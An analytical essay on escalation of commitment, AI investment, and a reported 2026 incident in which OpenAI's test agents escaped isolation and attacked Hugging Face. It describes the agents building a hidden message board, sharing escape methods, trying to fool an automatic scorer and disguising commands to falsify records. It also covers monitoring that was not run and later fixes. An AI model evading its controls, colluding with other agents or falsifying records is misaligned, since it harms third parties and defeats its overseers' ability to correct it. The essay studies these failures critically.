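Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of what has already been invested in it. Investors who continue after a loss are not necessarily doing this. Suppose a fund has spent $100 million on a lab, and another $50 million would buy a 30% chance of a $200 million return. That chance is worth $60 million, so the fund should invest. A 20% chance would be worth only $40 million, so the fund should stop. The $100 million is gone either way and shouldn't affect the decision.

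The psychologist Barry Staw made the idea famous with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 students to make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two.

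Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. This table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that went to the division chosen earlier:

| Who chose the division, and how it did | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chose it, and it did badly | $13.1m | $8.4m |
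| Participant chose it, and it did well | $9.2m | $11.5m |
| Someone else chose it, and it did badly | $9.4m | $7.0m |
| Someone else chose it, and it did well | $8.4m | $9.0m |

In Staw's experiment, students gave the most money to failing divisions that they had chosen themselves. He concluded that they were trying to justify their first decision. In a replication, people gave less to a division that had done badly, even if they had chosen it. They still favoured their own choices, but after good results as well as bad, so a wish to justify a mistake can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps they still believed they had picked the better division.

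*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), an earlier replication with 365 participants, found no escalation and reported that people "simply invested more in more promising projects". Dhanda and colleagues also failed to reproduce a 2007 finding that people are keener to continue a bet on whether a bus will arrive soon if they made the bet themselves. All of these decisions were imaginary, though, and a fund manager who has to explain a real loss to clients has far more to protect.

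The wider literature is more favourable to the idea. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined more than 160 studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012). People tended to persist more when they had already spent a lot of time or money, were responsible for the original decision, or were close to finishing. Members of close-knit groups also persisted more, which is relevant to investors who see themselves as part of a movement. However, the meta-analysis can only be as reliable as the studies in it, and it predates the failed replications.

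Sleesman and colleagues also found that people were more likely to stop when the decision was riskier, when they gathered more information, and when they knew what else they could do with the money. A fund could apply the last finding by comparing each new payment with its best alternative investment. Setting a limit in advance also helps, but in experiments published in 1995, the psychologist Chip Heath found that people who reached their budget sometimes abandoned projects that were still worth finishing.

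Fund managers may also persist because they benefit financially. A manager who collects fees on a fund and hopes to raise another has a reason to postpone admitting a loss, even if she has judged the evidence correctly. Sleesman and colleagues found that such conflicts of interest between managers and owners were associated with more escalation.

### How a promise creates obligations

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises about a technology affect its development. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, described how a promise becomes a requirement. Researchers promise that a technology will do something, funders give them money to make it happen, and the researchers then have to show progress. Other organisations make plans that depend on the promise, and soon many people would lose money or reputation if anyone abandoned it. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and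 van Lente brought this research together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006).

Belief in a promise can make it come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chipmakers planned their products around the forecast because they expected rivals to keep up with it, and their suppliers developed equipment on the same timetable. Moore had spotted a real trend, but it continued partly because companies believed in it and funded the work needed to sustain it.

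A false promise can survive because people who hired staff or signed contracts because they believed it will want to give it another year. Outsiders may also mistake their spending for evidence that the technology works. If nine investors are copying a tenth, their ten investments provide little more evidence than one.

AI labs now have very large obligations of this kind. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing to offer shares to the public. It can't meet those commitments unless its revenue grows or investors provide more money, so its managers, whatever they privately think of the company's prospects, need investors to stay confident. Investors can impose obligations too. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI,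 it reserved the right to provide far less if OpenAI didn't restructure as a for-profit business by the end of that year.

Investors may be especially prone to overconfidence because they are committed to a technology but do not build it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found the most certainty among people in this position. The engineers were less certain because they knew more about the technology's problems.

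### Theranos: a capability that didn't exist

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. But Theranos's own machine could do only a small number of tests, and the company ran most of the others on commercial machines, some of which it had modified. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Holmes of telling investors that Theranos would bring in more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, when it brought in little more than $100,000.

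Theranos showed warning signs years before it collapsed. In 2010 the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which was considering a partnership, hired a laboratory consultant, but Theranos wouldn't let him see its laboratory. Walgreens went ahead anyway. According to the journalist John Carreyrou, a Walgreens executive feared that a rival chain would sign a deal and Theranos's device would turn out to work. That fear was a sensible reason to stay interested, but it made checking the device more important.

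A start-up with a working machine may have secrets to protect, so a refusal to let visitors inspect it is fairly weak evidence that the machine doesn't work. But Theranos could have tested the same blood samples as a hospital laboratory and compared the results without revealing how its machine worked. A company with a working device would have had every reason to do this, so investors should have become much more doubtful when they couldn't get a convincing comparison.

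After Theranos opened centres in Walgreens shops in 2013, anyone could buy a test. Google's venture capital fund sent an employee to take one, soon grew suspicious and didn't invest. Other investors avoided asking questions. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100 million investment for the family of the future education secretary Betsy DeVos, testified that they had worried about losing their invitation to invest if they probed too much. In February 2015 the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis pointed out that Theranos had published almost nothing in the scientific literature. John Carreyrou's exposé in the *Wall Street Journal* followed that October, and by then investors who had relied on one another's judgment had little chance left to get out.

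Theranos could still raise money after the exposé. In December 2017 the investment firm Fortress agreed to lend it up to $100 million, secured by its patents. Fortress could hope to profit from the patents without believing in the blood tests, so the loan is little evidence of faith in Holmes. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

### Tesla: missed dates and a growing company

In October 2016 Musk said that every new Tesla had the hardware it needed to drive itself, and that one would cross the United States by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. No Tesla made that trip by the deadline. In April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but there were none. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. In January 2026 Musk announced that some of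 the cars had started carrying passengers without an employee inside.

Investors could check some of Tesla's claims about self-driving. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads have to report how far the cars drive, and in early 2018 Tesla reported no such miles for the previous year, while its rival Waymo reported more than 350,000. Tesla said it tested in other ways, such as simulation, which made the figure less damning. In a memo that became public in May 2021, California officials wrote that a Tesla engineer had told them one of Musk's claims did not match "engineering reality". This was much stronger evidence because the engineer was speaking against his employer's interest.

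Other facts came out too late to help early investors. In 2016 Tesla promoted its technology with a video of a car driving itself. The *New York Times* reported in December 2021, citing people who had worked on the video, that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during filming. Another engineer's testimony, which became public in January 2023, confirmed both points. In January 2025 Musk admitted that many customers who had paid for self-driving would need a new computer in their cars.

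Yet Tesla shareholders who ignored Musk's missed dates did extremely well. Tesla delivered about 76,000 cars in 2016 and 1.8 million in 2023, and its market value rose from about $30 billion to more than $1 trillion in five years. Its driving software also improved a lot. The missed dates were good evidence that Musk's predictions were unreliable, but only modest evidence against the company, which investors could judge by its car sales.

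The optimism probably also helped Tesla grow. In 2020 it sold about $12 billion of new shares at high prices, which gave it plenty of money for new factories. Nobody knows how much of the share price came from hopes about self-driving, but a promise that got the date wrong may have helped fund the technology's later progress. That could not have happened at Theranos, which had no working machine. Customers who bought the self-driving option early did worse than shareholders, because they gained nothing from rising car sales.

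Any comparison of an AI lab with these two companies should therefore consider what outsiders can test. Customers can use a lab's models and see whether they work, as Tesla's drivers could with their cars. They have much less chance to test its safety controls, so an investor may depend on the lab's own account of those controls almost as heavily as Theranos's investors depended on that company's claims.

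### OpenAI's funding after the July incident

Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion that October. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By 1 October the company was discussing raising a further $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and its revenue was nearing $70 billion, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*.

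Later that month OpenAI lowered the proposed valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cites sources who describe the deal as an "opportunistic" bridge to an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion by 6 November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*) and $15 billion by 12 November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

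The March valuation included the money raised in that round, while the $1.25 trillion excludes new money, so OpenAI's existing shares gained about 47% between the two, ignoring any shares issued since March. The incident clearly didn't frighten investors away, but nobody can know whether OpenAI would have obtained an even higher price without it.

The cut of about 11% in October isn't good evidence of a delayed reaction either. OpenAI had been discussing the higher figure more than two months after the attack, so the attack alone doesn't explain the later cut. In *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, Ehsan (2026) blames a gap between the company's "growth story and investor appetite". New worries about safety could have contributed, but so could a tougher negotiation over an unusually large sum.

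### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must describe the main risks to buyers. The risk section of Anthropic's October 2026 filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), a kind of warning that few companies have given prospective shareholders.

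Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger. He says it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated AI alignment mostly as an ordinary problem because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both descriptions can be right, since a very long list of risks can include little about the worst of them.

The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. A company that leaves out an important risk may face lawsuits if the risk materialises, so its lawyers have good reason to include extinction whether the managers put the chance at 20% or 0.1%. Investors can learn more from statements about what the company will do. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told them that it wouldn't slow the frontier of AI development on its own. It also said it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems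 build better AI systems. Many safety researchers regard that as one of the most dangerous things a lab could do, and Anthropic presented it to investors as the core of its business plan. (In an amended filing in November, it added that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.)

Shareholders won't have much power to change that plan. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of shares for as long as enough of them stay. An investor worried about safety can decline to buy or sell later, but can't expect to outvote the founders.

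The law also requires companies to disclose risks to investors, which can be quite different from risks to everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus covering the risks to the public. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If an AI system did $100 billion of damage to other companies and its developer had to pay for only $5 billion of it, the developer's share price would need to reflect only that $5 billion, plus any lost business. A pension fund that also owned shares in the damaged companies would have more reason to care about the other $95 billion.

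The risk of extinction may hardly affect share prices. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone knows that no investment would help her in that case, so she may choose shares based on what they would be worth in the other 90%.

### Three investors who would pay the same price

Three hypothetical investors are deciding whether to buy OpenAI shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation after the attack on Hugging Face. Before the attack, each thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI's safety controls were inadequate.

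One investor reads about the attack, decides it was a freak event and keeps her estimate at 20%. She may have failed to update. Another raises his estimate to 67%, as Bayes' rule required of the outside observer in the earlier example, but he thinks inadequate controls would reduce the company's value by only 2%. He therefore values OpenAI at about $12 billion less, a fall of under 1% that would be impossible to detect in a privately negotiated price. The third also expects the incident to cost OpenAI 5% of its value in lawsuits and lost customers. But she reasons that agents able to break into another company must be more capable than she had thought, so she adds 5% for the work they could do for paying customers.

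All three investors might buy the shares, and an outsider who saw only the price couldn't tell which had taken the evidence seriously. Their public statements wouldn't help much, because each would own shares and want other people to stay calm.

Researchers could learn more by privately asking investors, before and after an incident, how likely they think a future incident is and how much it would cost the company. They could also check whether investors asked for new safety conditions in their contracts, or whether insurers raised their prices. If OpenAI's shares eventually trade publicly, researchers could compare how their price changes right after news of an incident with how rival labs' share prices change. A sharp fall would show that investors expected the incident to cost the company money. But if the price didn't move, researchers would still have to ask investors why.

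## How OpenAI and its staff responded to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's staff saw signs that its AI agents were breaking out of their tests about six weeks before those agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They fixed some of the problems but let the tests continue. OpenAI has since published a detailed account of what its staff knew and when, so we can compare that with what they did. Poor communication inside the company explains more of what happened than normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as routine because earlier ones did no visible harm. Normalisation of deviance does fit one decision in June quite well.

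### Challenger and the O-rings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging the O-rings.

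Their design allowed for no damage. When they found some after the shuttle's second flight in 1981, they investigated, and tests suggested that a ring would still seal if it lost much more rubber. This gave them a safety margin, and they came to treat damage within it as normal. In 1984 they calculated the worst damage they could expect, found that it was within the margin, and formally accepted the risk, partly because each joint had a second ring as a backup.

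In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had got past a first ring altogether. They accepted this too, because the second ring had held. That spring, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it before every flight.

Challenger's launch was forecast to be far colder than any earlier one. Thiokol's engineers advised waiting, but their data were patchy, and a joint had leaked on a warm day too. Thiokol's managers overruled them. Some of those involved later said that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, although NASA normally expected contractors to prove a launch safe.

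Each decision followed NASA's rules and looked reasonable in light of the one before, and Vaughan did not think the managers had knowingly gambled with lives. She also blamed pressure to keep to the launch schedule and structural secrecy, her term for how an organisation's divisions keep information from people who need it. But schedule pressure or poor communication can cause an accident without normalisation, which requires people to examine an anomaly, accept it, and then judge the next one by that lower standard.

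### What staff saw before the attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its new models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. To see the models' full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But agents left one another messages on an internal server that supplied them with software, found ways onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the exercises.

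OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these earlier signs and responses:

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The training runs went on, and leaders of the July response did not grasp what the team had seen |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
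| 4–5 July | The server failed under heavy use, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the known weakness |
| 7 July | The rebuilt system seemed secure | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

On 27 June, responders connected the agents' activity with the message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the server takeover didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the weakness they knew about, and rebuilding the server happened to erase the agents' messages. By 8 July, agents had built a new board and were back on the internet.

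On 27 June, the responders had an alert and had also found a message board that agents weren't meant to have. With the alert alone, it might have been reasonable to let the test run. Suppose someone on call thought there was a 2% chance that agents were escaping. If a hacking test sets off such an alert 30% of the time when nothing is wrong and 60% of the time during an escape, the alert would raise that estimate only to about 4%. If the message board was 20 times as likely during an escape as otherwise, and the two signs were independent, the estimate should have risen to about 45%. Stopping the test for a few hours would then have been a precaution with little downside.

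On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, saying that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's version of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The *Times* had seen the messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no further security measures comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

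OpenAI's own findings suggest the employees' concern was well founded. It monitors many of its models with software that checks their written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but this monitoring did not run on the tests that led to the attack. Release dates are a less complete explanation, because OpenAI says it never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial product.

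### From disclosure to the August report

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers, but it did not yet know whose agents they were (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's own responders had found a server under unauthorised control less than two weeks earlier, so someone who knew about both events might have suspected a connection.

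A new security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It found evidence of its agents' involvement the next day and disclosed this publicly on the 21st. This quick disclosure is only modest evidence of candour, because OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its role secret for long. Hugging Face had already told the police about the attack, and the name of OpenAI's server had turned up in Hugging Face's own investigation.

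For the next few weeks OpenAI said little about why it had missed the earlier signs. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions at a press event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that an agent had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. One of them also said that monitoring systems had turned out to be disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI's later account confirms that agents shared escape methods, but the claim about disconnected monitors rests on that one source.

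On 26 August, OpenAI published its report and a shorter post for the public, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it wrote that they "should have", which admits that staff made a mistake and not only that an earlier response was possible. Lawyers may have preferred the report's weaker wording, since Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week.

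OpenAI also said the agents' behaviour arose in an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These conditions were not rare individually. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and they seldom gave up. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings during training, sometimes because training rewarded them for it. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

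OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". It didn't go as far as using the word "outlier" to blame freak conditions and protect a belief that its controls work.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is its most reassuring claim, but it is a little weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had used hindsight from its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. They would probably catch the incident used to improve them, but that tells us less about whether they would catch a different one. OpenAI itself warned that future incidents may not look like this one.

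### Two pauses

OpenAI shut down the model chiefly responsible on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. Eight days later, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards because of the incident and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, and that this work was delaying its research at significant cost.

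OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. It described this pause in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The September pause is the best evidence that the company had changed. In May, its staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, and work continued. Four months later, the company stopped its most important work for eleven days after a similar sign. Regulators were watching by then, so fear of the courts may have contributed, but a company that still thought such events unimportant would probably not have stopped that work.

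OpenAI had also changed its rules for the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test, much as Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was dangerous. The new rule instead requires a reason to continue, which may be more useful than telling people to take warnings seriously because it still works when they are unsure what a warning means.

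Some people doubted OpenAI's sincerity from the start. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called the company's July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A frightening story about a powerful model can be good advertising. Scott Alexander responds in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it stop training, though he'd have to retract this if OpenAI had needed to stop for technical reasons anyway.

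### The dismissals and California's lawsuit

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the attack. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

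OpenAI said the three employees it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to the employees' communication with METR.

Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "Talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says it had given her access for recruiting and never removed it, despite her request.

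In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to a news site and denied any wrongdoing with METR. They said colleagues had become "afraid to speak" and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to limit what outside auditors could see.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The link with the investigation looks suspicious, but less so if most of the safety staff had worked on it, because any two people dismissed from that group would then probably have worked on it too. Even if OpenAI's reasons were good, keeping them vague was risky when the company had just concluded that it needed staff to report problems faster. As with the earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, colleagues who don't know which rule someone broke may avoid outside auditors altogether.

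According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state has its own reasons to present the facts as unfavorably to OpenAI as possible, but the case could uncover internal messages that show why staff let the June test continue.

### Surprise, alarm and a charge of negligence

Ajeya Cotra, the author of the "bio anchors" forecast, was one of the people who investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research. Afterwards she published a list of five things she had got wrong at the outset:

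- She had expected a few agents, but found about 1,200 communicating and 700 taking part in the attack.
- She had thought that talk of agents "leaving notes" might be garbled, but their main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files.
- She had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. They already had a way to get those, and mostly wanted to learn how to fool the automatic scorer.
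- She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group.
- She hadn't expected serious attempts to falsify records of what they had done, yet about 7% of the transcripts contained a disguised command.

Such a specific list is much easier to check than a general statement that the incident was surprising. But every error on it was an underestimate of the danger, which was easier for her to admit than an overestimate would have been. She concluded that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover. That is a judgment, and readers can accept all five corrections without sharing it. Platformer reported that her account set off new discussion of whether lawmakers should prepare ways to slow AI down.

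Altman said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander finds this reaction hard to understand, because people who had read about AI risk should have expected something like it. He has a point about the basic possibility that agents might break out, since someone who was already nearly certain of this had little left to learn. But Cotra had read at least as much as Altman, and the scale still surprised her.

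The economist Tyler Cowen seems to have taken some comfort from how little damage the attack did. Alexander compares this to feeling the first light rain of a hurricane and concluding that the storm will be mild. The comparison works only if later incidents will be worse, which Alexander expects because AI keeps improving. The limited damage is still some evidence for Cowen's view, since a very destructive first incident would have been worse news.

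Other critics saw the incident as an ordinary security failure. One reader of Cotra's account asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on a machine with no internet connection. The agents shared a single password for the software server, which could reach the internet. Independent researchers told the *New York Times* that they had found other flaws in OpenAI's security and that the company had at first disregarded their reports.

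OpenAI replies that it had tested its isolation system, and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws. That is a reasonable excuse for the first escape, in May, but a weaker one for July, because by then staff had seen agents get out through the same server. After OpenAI blocked the known flaws, the agents found another within days. OpenAI did not completely remove the server from its testing system until 20 July, after the attack, though it could have done so two weeks earlier.

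Even if simple negligence caused the incident, the agents' behaviour was unusual. A bank that negligently left its vault open would still want to know why its own employees robbed it. Similarly, people who blame negligence may be right about the cause and still have something to learn about the models.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the development of automated AI research, in case the world needs to. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

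Journalists linked the letter to the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that a wave of rogue AI incidents had prompted it, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that it came in the wake of the breach. The letter was published in the week after the disclosure, which supports this link. If the organisers had been equally likely to publish in any week of the second half of 2026, the chance of their publishing that week was about 4%, compared with perhaps 50% if the attack prompted them.

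The letter's text suggests that it was not a response to the attack. It discusses AI systems that speed up AI research and never mentions the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* notes that on 4 June, well before the attack, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Anthropic cited its June research when it endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Seven days would also be a short time to get staff at several rival companies to agree on a text and to collect over a thousand signatures.

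Most likely, the idea for the letter was already being developed before the attack, and the attack affected when the letter came out or how many people signed. Signatories' comments fit this explanation. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock", and an OpenAI employee wrote that recent events had shown the need for more work on alignment. A dated early draft would show whether this explanation is right.

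The pattern of signatures is also informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count from the evening of 28 July, which used LinkedIn to estimate how many people each company employed:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and its DeepMind lab | 199 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's staff signed at a third of the rate of Anthropic's staff, even though OpenAI was the company that had lost control of its agents. This suggests that alarm about the attack was not the main motive for signing. Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI, so the difference probably has more to do with who works at each company than with who had changed their mind.

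Signing was also fairly safe, since senior executives supported the letter. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, 867 of 1,134 signatories had given their names. In 2024, all four signatories of the "right to warn" letter who still worked at OpenAI had stayed anonymous, but that letter criticised employers. The signatures in 2026 show that many staff were worried, but not that they would have said so against their managers' wishes.

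The letter was consistent with the companies' missions, so employees could sign it without doubting that they should keep building AI. It opened with the claim that AI could help to create "a dramatically better future", and it didn't call for any lab to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter, describing the issue as "at the core of our mission" and placing the possible need for a slowdown "at some point in the future".

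Some signatories went much further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is "to survive", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that an indefinite ban might become necessary. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter itself for "softpedaling" a danger that could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all sign. But the vagueness also makes a signature weak evidence of what any particular signatory believes.

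The letter's signatories kept the common belief that someone else would build the technology anyway, writing that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. But they asked for arrangements that would make that belief false. If governments create those arrangements and the labs still refuse to slow down, competition will be a much harder excuse to believe.

Critics already found it hard to believe. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the labs' leaders that "They could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and others suspected established companies of trying to shut out new rivals. OpenAI's two pauses show that a leading lab can stop some work alone for a few weeks, but not that it could stop for a year. Alexander estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, because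 its staff and computing power would go elsewhere.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the week after the disclosure, argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied (the writer's fiancé works at Anthropic). The letter suggests that many people inside the labs took the wider danger seriously, though the attack may not have been their reason. Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier recorded estimates of how the world would respond to advanced AI, and he raised the chance of a coordinated slowdown when he saw the letter.

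### How well does normalisation of deviance fit?

The decision on 27 June comes closest to what Vaughan described. Staff investigated an anomaly, judged it tolerable and carried on. AI models had been cheating on tests for at least a decade, and OpenAI wrote that it had patched the vast majority of the tricks it had seen. Agents that passed notes to cheat could easily have looked like one more case, much as a damaged O-ring looked normal to engineers once they had a safety margin for it.

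The rest of NASA's story fits OpenAI less well. NASA's engineers accepted worse and worse damage over five years, in formal reviews that their superiors knew about. OpenAI's warnings came within about six weeks, and the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board, so they couldn't have accepted its risk. When they learned that something had taken over the server, they shut it down. Their repair was inadequate, but they hadn't decided that a takeover was acceptable.

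Poor communication is the best-supported explanation. One team saw agents on the internet in May and other staff found the message board in June, but the people who most needed to know in July weren't clearly aware of either fact. OpenAI admits this. Admissions usually deserve extra weight, but this one deserves only a little, because admitting that a message didn't get through is less damaging than admitting that the company knew and carried on.

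Schedule pressure probably contributed too. If the emails in the *New York Times* are typical, executives put release dates ahead of better monitoring, which might have caught the agents in time. The quick return to testing on 7 July also suggests that people were in a hurry. But this doesn't show that the on-call staff in June had a deadline in mind, and they may just have misjudged what they saw.

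Hindsight makes all of these failures look more obvious than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. We see the few alerts that came before the attack, but not the hundreds of others that may have meant nothing. This is a fair defence of the person who read the June alert, but a poor one for the failure in May, because OpenAI had forbidden those agents to use the internet, and people could notice that they were using it without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

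Records from the team that saw this behaviour in May would best show which explanation is right. If team members wrote that models always do this sort of thing, they had normalised it. If they reported it but nobody passed the report on, communication failed. If they asked for the runs to stop and were told about a release date, the schedule was at fault.

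## How labs judge safety evidence about their own models

OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge the June alert on the spot. Labs usually judge safety evidence much more slowly, in long reports on whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, which gives a preferred conclusion more chances to affect the result. In 2026 Anthropic loosened some of its safety rules as its models approached the limits those rules set, but it also published embarrassing findings about itself. Outside reviewers caught problems its staff had missed, although Anthropic kept the right to decide how much of the evidence the reviewers could publish.

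### From a test to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a lab has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. To check whether a model has reached one, a lab's staff choose a test, compare the result with the threshold and write up their reasoning, and then someone decides what to do.

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon, or directly observe it taking over a lab's research before it does so. Staff therefore use proxies, which are easier to measure and should rise or fall with the danger, but their conclusion can depend on which proxy they choose. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's staff informally estimated that internal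 models sped up their own work about 12 times. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

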